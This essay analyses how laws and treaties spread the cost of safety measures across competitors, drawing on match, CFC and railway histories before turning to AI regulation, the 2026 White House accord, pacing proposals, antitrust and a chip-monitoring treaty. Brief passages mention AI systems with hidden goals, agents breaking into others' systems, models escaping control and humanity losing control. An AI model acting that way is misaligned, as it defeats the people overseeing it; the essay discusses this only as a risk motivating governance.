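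Governments that wanted to ban white phosphorus matches worried that acting alone would raise their manufacturers' costs while rivals abroad kept selling the cheaper matches. Finland and Denmark had banned them anyway in the 1870s. When European governments met at Bern in 1905 to draft a common ban, they made it conditional on Japan, a large exporter of matches, joining too, and Japan didn't. The following year seven countries signed a treaty without that condition, agreeing not to make, import or sell white phosphorus matches. The import ban protected manufacturers in their home markets, though Japanese matches could still undercut them elsewhere. Britain, India, China, Japan and others joined later, and Hungary did not join until 1925.

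The United States stayed outside the treaty and used a tax instead, because lawyers doubted that Congress had the power to forbid a product made within a single state. A 1912 law taxed white phosphorus matches made after 1 July 1913 at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsaleable. It also prohibited imports from the same date and exports a year later. Because of the export ban, manufacturers lost any foreign customers who still wanted the cheaper match, but the ban protected workers, who would have breathed the same fumes wherever the matches were sold.

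The tax would have been much harder to pass if one company had controlled the substitute. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the sesquisulfide match, so without white phosphorus its competitors would have had to buy from it or pay it licence fees. *Appalachian History* recounts that President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and that it did so on 28 January 1911. The company lost its licence fees, but the tax kept rivals from undercutting its new match with white phosphorus. Charles Nagel, Taft's Secretary of Commerce and Labor, made a similar, more general argument that year in a speech on industrial safety. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* quotes him as saying that "it takes the government to establish the rules of the game".

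Enforcement was also fairly easy. Chemists soon had a quick test that could tell white phosphorus from the harmless substitutes, so an inspector could check a box of matches without knowing anything about the factory. The disease disappeared from the American industry once manufacturers stopped using white phosphorus, fifteen years after the French invention and about sixty years after safety matches first went on sale.

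### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics, because the chemicals are stable and hardly poisonous. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The damage would fall on everyone, including later generations and people who had never owned a refrigerator, so an individual buyer of a CFC refrigerator would bear almost none of it.

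DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if evidence showed they were harmful, and in the following years it looked for alternatives. *Du Pont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) reports that the company published findings in 1980 that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and had the right physical properties for some but not all uses of CFCs. It already produced one of them, CFC-22, in large quantities. Refrigerator makers could have used CFC-22 more widely but would have needed different equipment.

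DuPont could have begun selling the partial substitutes it had found in 1980, but Smith (1998) describes it as leading the industry's opposition to further controls until 1985 and denying that the science justified them. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile case study, the company also suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected the government to act. If that is right, DuPont had funded the research because it expected regulation.

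Smith dates the change to 1986. From then until 1988, DuPont lobbied for a binding international agreement and for larger cuts than negotiators had planned. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which made the danger much harder to deny. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's interests had also shifted, because CFCs were becoming less profitable just as promising alternatives had appeared, and international rules gave DuPont and a few other producers a chance to sell new chemicals at a better profit.

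An example with invented prices shows why the rules had to be international. CFCs cost $1 a pound and the substitute costs $3. Without a rule, refrigerator makers keep buying CFCs, and DuPont sells very little of the substitute. If only the United States bans CFCs, DuPont can charge $3 at home, but European producers keep selling CFCs to the rest of the world at $1. If every large market bans CFCs, customers have to buy substitutes, and the few companies able to make these have the market to themselves. DuPont's 1987 testimony to Congress, quoted in *Du Pont*, fits this reasoning. The company saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", which leaves room for regulation that binds every country.

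The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set such a rule. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer countries got ten more years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them. Without these bans, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories and supplied everyone else. The bans closed members' markets to any country that stayed out, so it lost more exports with every country that joined. The American railways' right to turn away cars without compatible brakes had worked in much the same way.

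On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise. The campaigners' case study treats this letter as proof that DuPont was still resisting effective controls. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's account of DuPont lobbying for stronger controls, unless the company was asking for more in the negotiations than it was prepared to do alone. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, calls the decision the end of nearly two decades of "tergiversation". David Doniger, a lawyer for an environmental group that had pressed for deeper cuts, welcomed the late change of position in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

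DuPont made this promise before it had all the substitutes. It had new products for foam packaging and cleaning circuit boards, but its main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners was a compound called 134a. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont and Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, each expected at least five years of health and environmental tests before their new compounds could go on sale. DuPont warned that if alternatives weren't ready in time, architects might have to redesign sealed buildings with windows that open.

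Giving up CFCs turned out to be mostly easier than the companies had feared. By January 1990, AT&T hoped to stop using them by 1994, and IBM, Boeing and General Electric had also announced plans to phase them out, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Some electronics manufacturers saved money by changing their soldering process so that they could skip the cleaning step. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and credits later revisions with making it effective. Governments brought the deadline forward twice, and industrial countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. From 1990 they also paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of poorer member countries.

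### Who was harmed and who could undercut

The table sets the four cases side by side. The last column starts when a workable version of the technology existed.

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | Cost once the rule applied | Rivals abroad | Time to near-universal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers | Railway workers | Partly repaid by faster work | Hardly any | About 27 years |
| Air bags | Buyers and their passengers | Probably lower per car, with larger volumes | Covered when they sold in the US | About 25 years |
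| Matches | Factory workers | Lower for Diamond's competitors, who got the patent free | Covered at home, not in every export market | 15 years in the US, from the sesquisulfide match |
| CFCs | Everyone | Lower than companies feared | Covered by trade limits | About 16 years in rich countries, from DuPont's 1980 findings |

Harm to the buyer is not enough to make a market supply safety quickly. Air bags protect car buyers, yet they took about as long as couplers, which protected workers whose deaths cost the railways $200 each. Buyers who benefit from a safeguard still have to understand it, believe in it and find it on sale at a reasonable price. But how the rules came about did depend on who was harmed. Car buyers could end an annoying requirement by complaining to Congress, while match workers had no such influence and depended on Andrews and Hamilton to count them.

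In most of these cases, the cost fell or turned out to be smaller than the companies had said, for different reasons. Railways benefited because matching equipment is more useful when every railway has it. Air bags became cheaper to make as production grew, and match companies could use a patent for free. Companies that used CFCs looked harder for alternatives once they knew the chemicals would be phased out, and some found that they hadn't needed CFCs. These cases don't show that costs always fall. Regulators tend to require a technology when they already expect it to become affordable, and opponents of a law have a reason to exaggerate its cost, as the railway lobbyists probably did. A careful comparison would need the actual price of each technology before and after the rule, and those prices are hard to find for couplers and matches.

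Two obstacles kept firms from acting alone, and they call for different remedies. An American railway in 1890 would have welcomed automatic couplers if all the other railways had them too. Once nearly every car was equipped, a company gained nothing by going back to the link and pin, because its old cars would have been a nuisance on every line. Congress mainly had to get the railways to change at about the same time. However, if all its rivals had given up white phosphorus, a match company in 1912 could have taken their customers by continuing to use it, so the law had to keep punishing cheats for as long as the cheap material existed. The same was true of CFCs, which smugglers sold for years after the ban.

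The argument that competing developers will abandon a costly alignment technique assumes that a developer gains by being the only one to abandon it. In the models of races, an unsafe developer gains most when everyone else is careful. But some AI safeguards may be more like railway couplers. If developers agreed on a common format for recording what AI agents do, a company whose agents work with other companies' agents could find it inconvenient to be the only one not using it. A developer that refused to make its models' chains of thought readable, however, might gain by being the only one. A safeguard therefore needs a treaty with inspectors if a lone defector would profit, and only a standard and a deadline otherwise.

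These histories are some evidence that a technique can be worth developing before it is competitive. Automatic couplers were uncompetitive in 1888 because a railway that bought them for its whole fleet paid at once and got little in return until other railways followed. Air bags were even less competitive in the 1970s, when buyers refused them at the price of the day. Both are now standard, in part because people had worked out how to make them before a legislature was ready to require them. Each of the rules described here came after somebody had shown that a substitute at least partly worked, but the substitute did not have to be cheap.

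A workable substitute was not enough to make firms switch. Safety matches had been on sale for half a century when governments met at Bern to ban white phosphorus matches. Christiano's prediction about what firms do when safety costs them something holds up reasonably well across these industries, with a few exceptions such as the western railways, the Salvation Army and Ford's standard features. But the histories are evidence against the further claim that a costly technique is therefore wasted.

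### How far this carries over to AI

All four cases ended with the safer technology in general use, which is partly why people still study them. A fair sample would also include cases that went badly, such as leaded petrol. Carmakers and oil companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s even though they knew of other ways to stop engines from knocking, and doctors warned at the time that lead was poisonous. The United States finished removing it from fuel for ordinary cars only in 1996, and the last country did so in 2021. If we counted every hazard for which a safer but more expensive option existed, the usual delay might be much longer than 15 to 27 years, and some of the hazards would still exist today.

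The harms were also visible, at least once somebody looked. People can count or measure crushed hands, diseased jaws and a hole in the ozone layer, and the number of injured trainmen was a better argument in Congress than any theory of accidents could have been. The match industry shows how much depended on counting the harms. Incidents in which AI agents break into other companies' systems are visible in a somewhat similar way, but an AI system's hidden goals would leave nothing to count, and there is no quick chemical test for them.

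None of these industries had a race that the leader could win for good. A railway that saved money by keeping the link and pin for another year improved its accounts slightly but didn't gain control of the country's transport. Ford could spend a year advertising door latches while Chevrolet advertised speed, then try something else in 1957. In models where a developer who is 1% faster takes the whole prize, a year's lead decides the outcome, and nobody can say from the history of matches how a company would behave if it believed it was in such a race. The CFC case is closest to AI in who was harmed, since almost all the harm fell on people who weren't party to the sale. But DuPont stood to profit from the substitute once the rule was in place, and a company that expected to lose a decisive lead by slowing down might have no such compensation.

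These societies could also survive slow adoption. Between 1893, when Congress passed the law on couplers, and 1900, when the last extension ran out, coupling cars killed 1,534 American trainmen and injured about 45,700. Each accident was separate, so the railways could still install the equipment after many deaths. The worst failures that alignment researchers have in mind, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, would not leave developers time to comply in stages.

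## Laws and agreements that make every developer bear the cost

A developer who skips a costly alignment technique gains an advantage only over rivals who use it. If a law makes all of them use it, they still pay the alignment tax, but paying it no longer puts any of them behind. Suppose that answering a typical question costs $1.00 with the unaligned baseline, $1.20 with one alignment technique and $1.30 with another. Without a law, the developer of the unaligned system can undercut the other two. If a law forbids that system, each technique has to compete only with other permitted systems, and the $1.30 technique is about 8% more expensive than its cheapest competitor instead of 30%.

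Such laws and agreements work only if they reach every developer who could otherwise win, which is why the match treaty and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

### Leaving out one developer

Suppose companies A, B and C each take 12 months to build a new generation of models. B is one month behind A, and C is six months behind. A safeguard adds four months to every generation. The table shows the months in which each company finishes its first three generations.

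| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the safeguard | 12, 24, 36 | 13, 25, 37 | 18, 30, 42 |
| A rule covers all three | 16, 32, 48 | 17, 33, 49 | 22, 38, 54 |
| A rule leaves out C | 16, 32, 48 | 17, 33, 49 | 18, 30, 42 |

When the rule covers everyone, each generation takes longer but the gaps between the companies stay the same. When it leaves out C, A still finishes the first generation two months before C, but C finishes the second two months before A and the third six months before A. A and B then have a strong reason to lobby for the repeal of a rule that looked harmless in its first year.

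If the safeguard added four months only once, A would stay two months ahead of C for good. If C had started only three months behind, it would finish the first generation before A. The example also assumes that C can keep up its speed without relying on A. A company that advances mainly by copying the leader will slow down when the leader does, and may never overtake it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pause by the US and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. By these estimates, a US law could impose a single four-month delay without giving China the lead, but it couldn't repeat that delay for every generation of models.

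### What the laws require

The main AI laws that apply to frontier developers equalise the costs of documentation, testing and reporting, but none requires a particular alignment technique. The table compares three of these laws with the voluntary accord that the White House announced in September 2026.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they all have to pay for | Maximum penalty | What is left out |
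|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone offering such a model in the EU, with stricter duties for the riskiest | Documentation; for the riskiest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Most models that a developer uses only internally |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publishing and following a safety framework; reports on new models and incidents | $1 million per violation | Whatever a company leaves out of its framework |
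| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Everyone who didn't sign |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to equalising the alignment tax across developers, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks they find. But it lets them choose how, and its code of practice, which is one way to show compliance, lets them set their own level of acceptable risk. Two companies can therefore both comply while one spends far more on safeguards than the other.

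California's law depends even more on what companies decide. It penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes companies' promises more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because they have to pay for any expensive safeguards they promise. A company could also write into its framework that it may relax a safeguard when rivals do, much as several frontier safety policies already allow.

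Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can discover that a company isn't doing what it says, which a published report may not reveal. But models released in 2026 and 2027 will have been in use for some time before the first audits.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million under the EU's 3% cap and $1 million in California. Suppose the company saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires, and regulators catch it one time in five. Its expected fine would be at most $120 million in Europe and $200,000 in California. Only the European fine is large enough to deter it, although bad publicity might cost it more than either fine.

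Both laws use training compute to decide which models matter, and this can miss capable ones. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% of the European threshold and 4% of the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as risky, but it has to notice the model first. Better algorithms also let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

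Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that, in an essay the same month, he asked for mandatory tests of whether advanced models could aid cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research. Such tests would put the same burden of finding dangers on every developer. For the burden of removing them to be equal too, the government would also have to block models that failed, which the article's title suggests he wanted.

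### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In its summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

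The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits companies to monitoring the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in training and in use. The accord commits them to watching for problems and fixing them, but it doesn't specify which techniques they should use.

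The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company can hire an auditor who spends a year inside its research systems while another hires one who reads its documents for a week. Unless the companies agree on minimum standards, the more careful company will still be at a disadvantage.

After a meeting with AI companies on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee review its compliance by the same day. How much these standards equalise the burden on developers will depend on how demanding they are. Companies that write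 their own minimum have a reason to choose one that the least careful of them already meets.

According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law would bind developers who haven't signed the voluntary agreement and could add penalties. The agreement may make legislating easier, since lawmakers can see what the steps cost before requiring them.

### The calls for pacing

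In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from staff at AI companies, called for developers to slow down together, which would cost them more than audits. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would first embed outside experts as evaluators, with the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

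The replies were more supportive of the first step than of the rest of the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk answered, "Dario is right." The article notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Zuckerberg, who had implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, later welcomed the accord, which does not call for any delay.

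A company can admit evaluators on its own with little risk to its competitive position, but it may lose its lead if it slows down alone. The companies agreed most readily on the step that least threatened their position, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also encourage safeguards, through a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better recruits and their rivals copy them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, a few such messages make the other companies much more interested in the practice. This can spread an alignment tax without any law, as long as talented researchers care about the safeguard and can see who has adopted it. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company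 in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

The November essay also outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three resemble provisions already in some laws and the accord. The last two would delay every developer, for example through the wait he wants before a company uses a new model for AI research. He prefers a law that targets all US frontier companies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

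President Trump has refused to go that far. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had some "bad elements" to manage but that the US opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). Soon afterwards, he told Fox News that he would consider reasonable regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

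Together these statements suggest that he would accept a rule with a small cost but reject one with a large cost. If so, they support Christiano's premise that a higher alignment tax makes agreement harder. A technique that adds 1% to running costs could fit within what the president calls "moderate regulations", but a long halt could not.

### Slowing down together under antitrust law

Companies could agree to slow down without a law, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a way to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers might find it hard to tell a pacing agreement from an anticompetitive one, because under both, better models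 arrive later and no company has to fear that a rival will release one first.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The waiver would let companies compare dangers and safeguards, while the exemption would let them agree on release dates.

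Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it.

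Existing guidance partly supports Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs that an attack is under way. The statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet AI companies with specific concerns, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

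The legal risk has already led to a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within about a week of Amodei's essay, alleging an agreement to slow AI. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Parallel statements don't prove an agreement, and the suit may well fail, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing delays with each other. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection.

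Antitrust law is more lenient toward joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that registered research ventures can face, though Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Companies that pool their research to make an alignment technique cheaper probably face less legal risk than companies that agree to delay until one is ready. They can also lobby together for a law that delays them all. So companies can cooperate fairly safely to reduce the alignment tax, but they need a government to make every developer bear a large one.

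### Washington and Beijing

A law that binds American companies still leaves out Chinese companies, which would matter most to a US company deciding whether to accept a long delay. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders then met in Washington and agreed to set up the channel. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

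In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither measure makes developers in both countries bear the same cost, but they might make a later agreement easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can restrain each other only if they notice quickly when one of them speeds up. A warning about an accident reveals little about a rival's pace, but shared testing methods could help each side judge what the other has built.

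In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi came closer to accepting the same burden. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Waiting for a commander's approval slows an army down, so one that accepted this rule alone might be at a disadvantage. If both sides accept it, neither loses speed relative to the other. But neither can easily check whether a person makes the other side's decisions, and each gains most by cheating when the other complies.

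Bessent kept this agreement separate from the commercial race. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC, and he described Chinese models as dangerous. By his account, the governments are willing to limit certain uses of AI while still competing to build it.

### An agreement that counts chips

Scher and colleagues' draft would stop that competition through a coalition, led by the US and China, that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, which falls below the European and Californian thresholds, would have been illegal to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

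The draft relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Verification would work in three stages:

1. Governments find the chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. They track new chips from the factory so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
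3. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of this work.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would reach 10²² operations in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in roughly two years. Given the limits on training, one hidden cluster of the permitted size would therefore be too slow to be much of a threat. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks, so inspectors would have to find most of them.

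The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, which is harder to check because testing a good idea may take few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could weaken their plan, that the plan would give up the American lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They also expect inspections to create a risk of leaking secrets.

Alignment techniques would hardly need to be competitive while such an agreement held, because nobody would be allowed to build the rival system. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build advanced AI safely and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Scher and colleagues think developers aren't on track to solve alignment in time, and they would make China a founding member of the agreement. Both sides accept that the US would achieve little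 by stopping alone.

### Open models and small companies

Rules can miss people who run open-weight models as well as developers in other countries. A law can make a model's developer test it before release, but it can't easily reach the thousands of people who later run copies without filters or monitoring. A government also can't recall a model that people have already copied. If a rule raises the price of closed models by 30%, some customers will switch to open ones, which were already much cheaper on OpenRouter. The problem is smaller for the most advanced systems, as long as open models remain behind them and few people have enough computing power to run systems that advanced.

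Rules can also help the largest companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million, so the rule affects which company wins. Ferguson said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

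The cost of good evaluators may make this worse. The American Conservative, which opposes Amodei's plan, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, few smaller developers could afford the same. An evaluator with a contract of that size also has a reason to keep its client happy.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the company proposing a slower pace is in the lead. A leading company does gain if everyone freezes in place. But a company is also best able to slow down when it is ahead, so a leader's proposal of a rule is little evidence of whether the rule is good.

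Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them, as California partly does with its revenue threshold. But an exempt company that is only a few months behind is in the same position as company C. Governments could instead pay part of smaller companies' compliance costs, although small subsidies made some of the modelled races more dangerous. They could also base duties on what a model can do, whoever built it. A small company would then pay nothing for a harmless model but the full cost of making a dangerous one safe.
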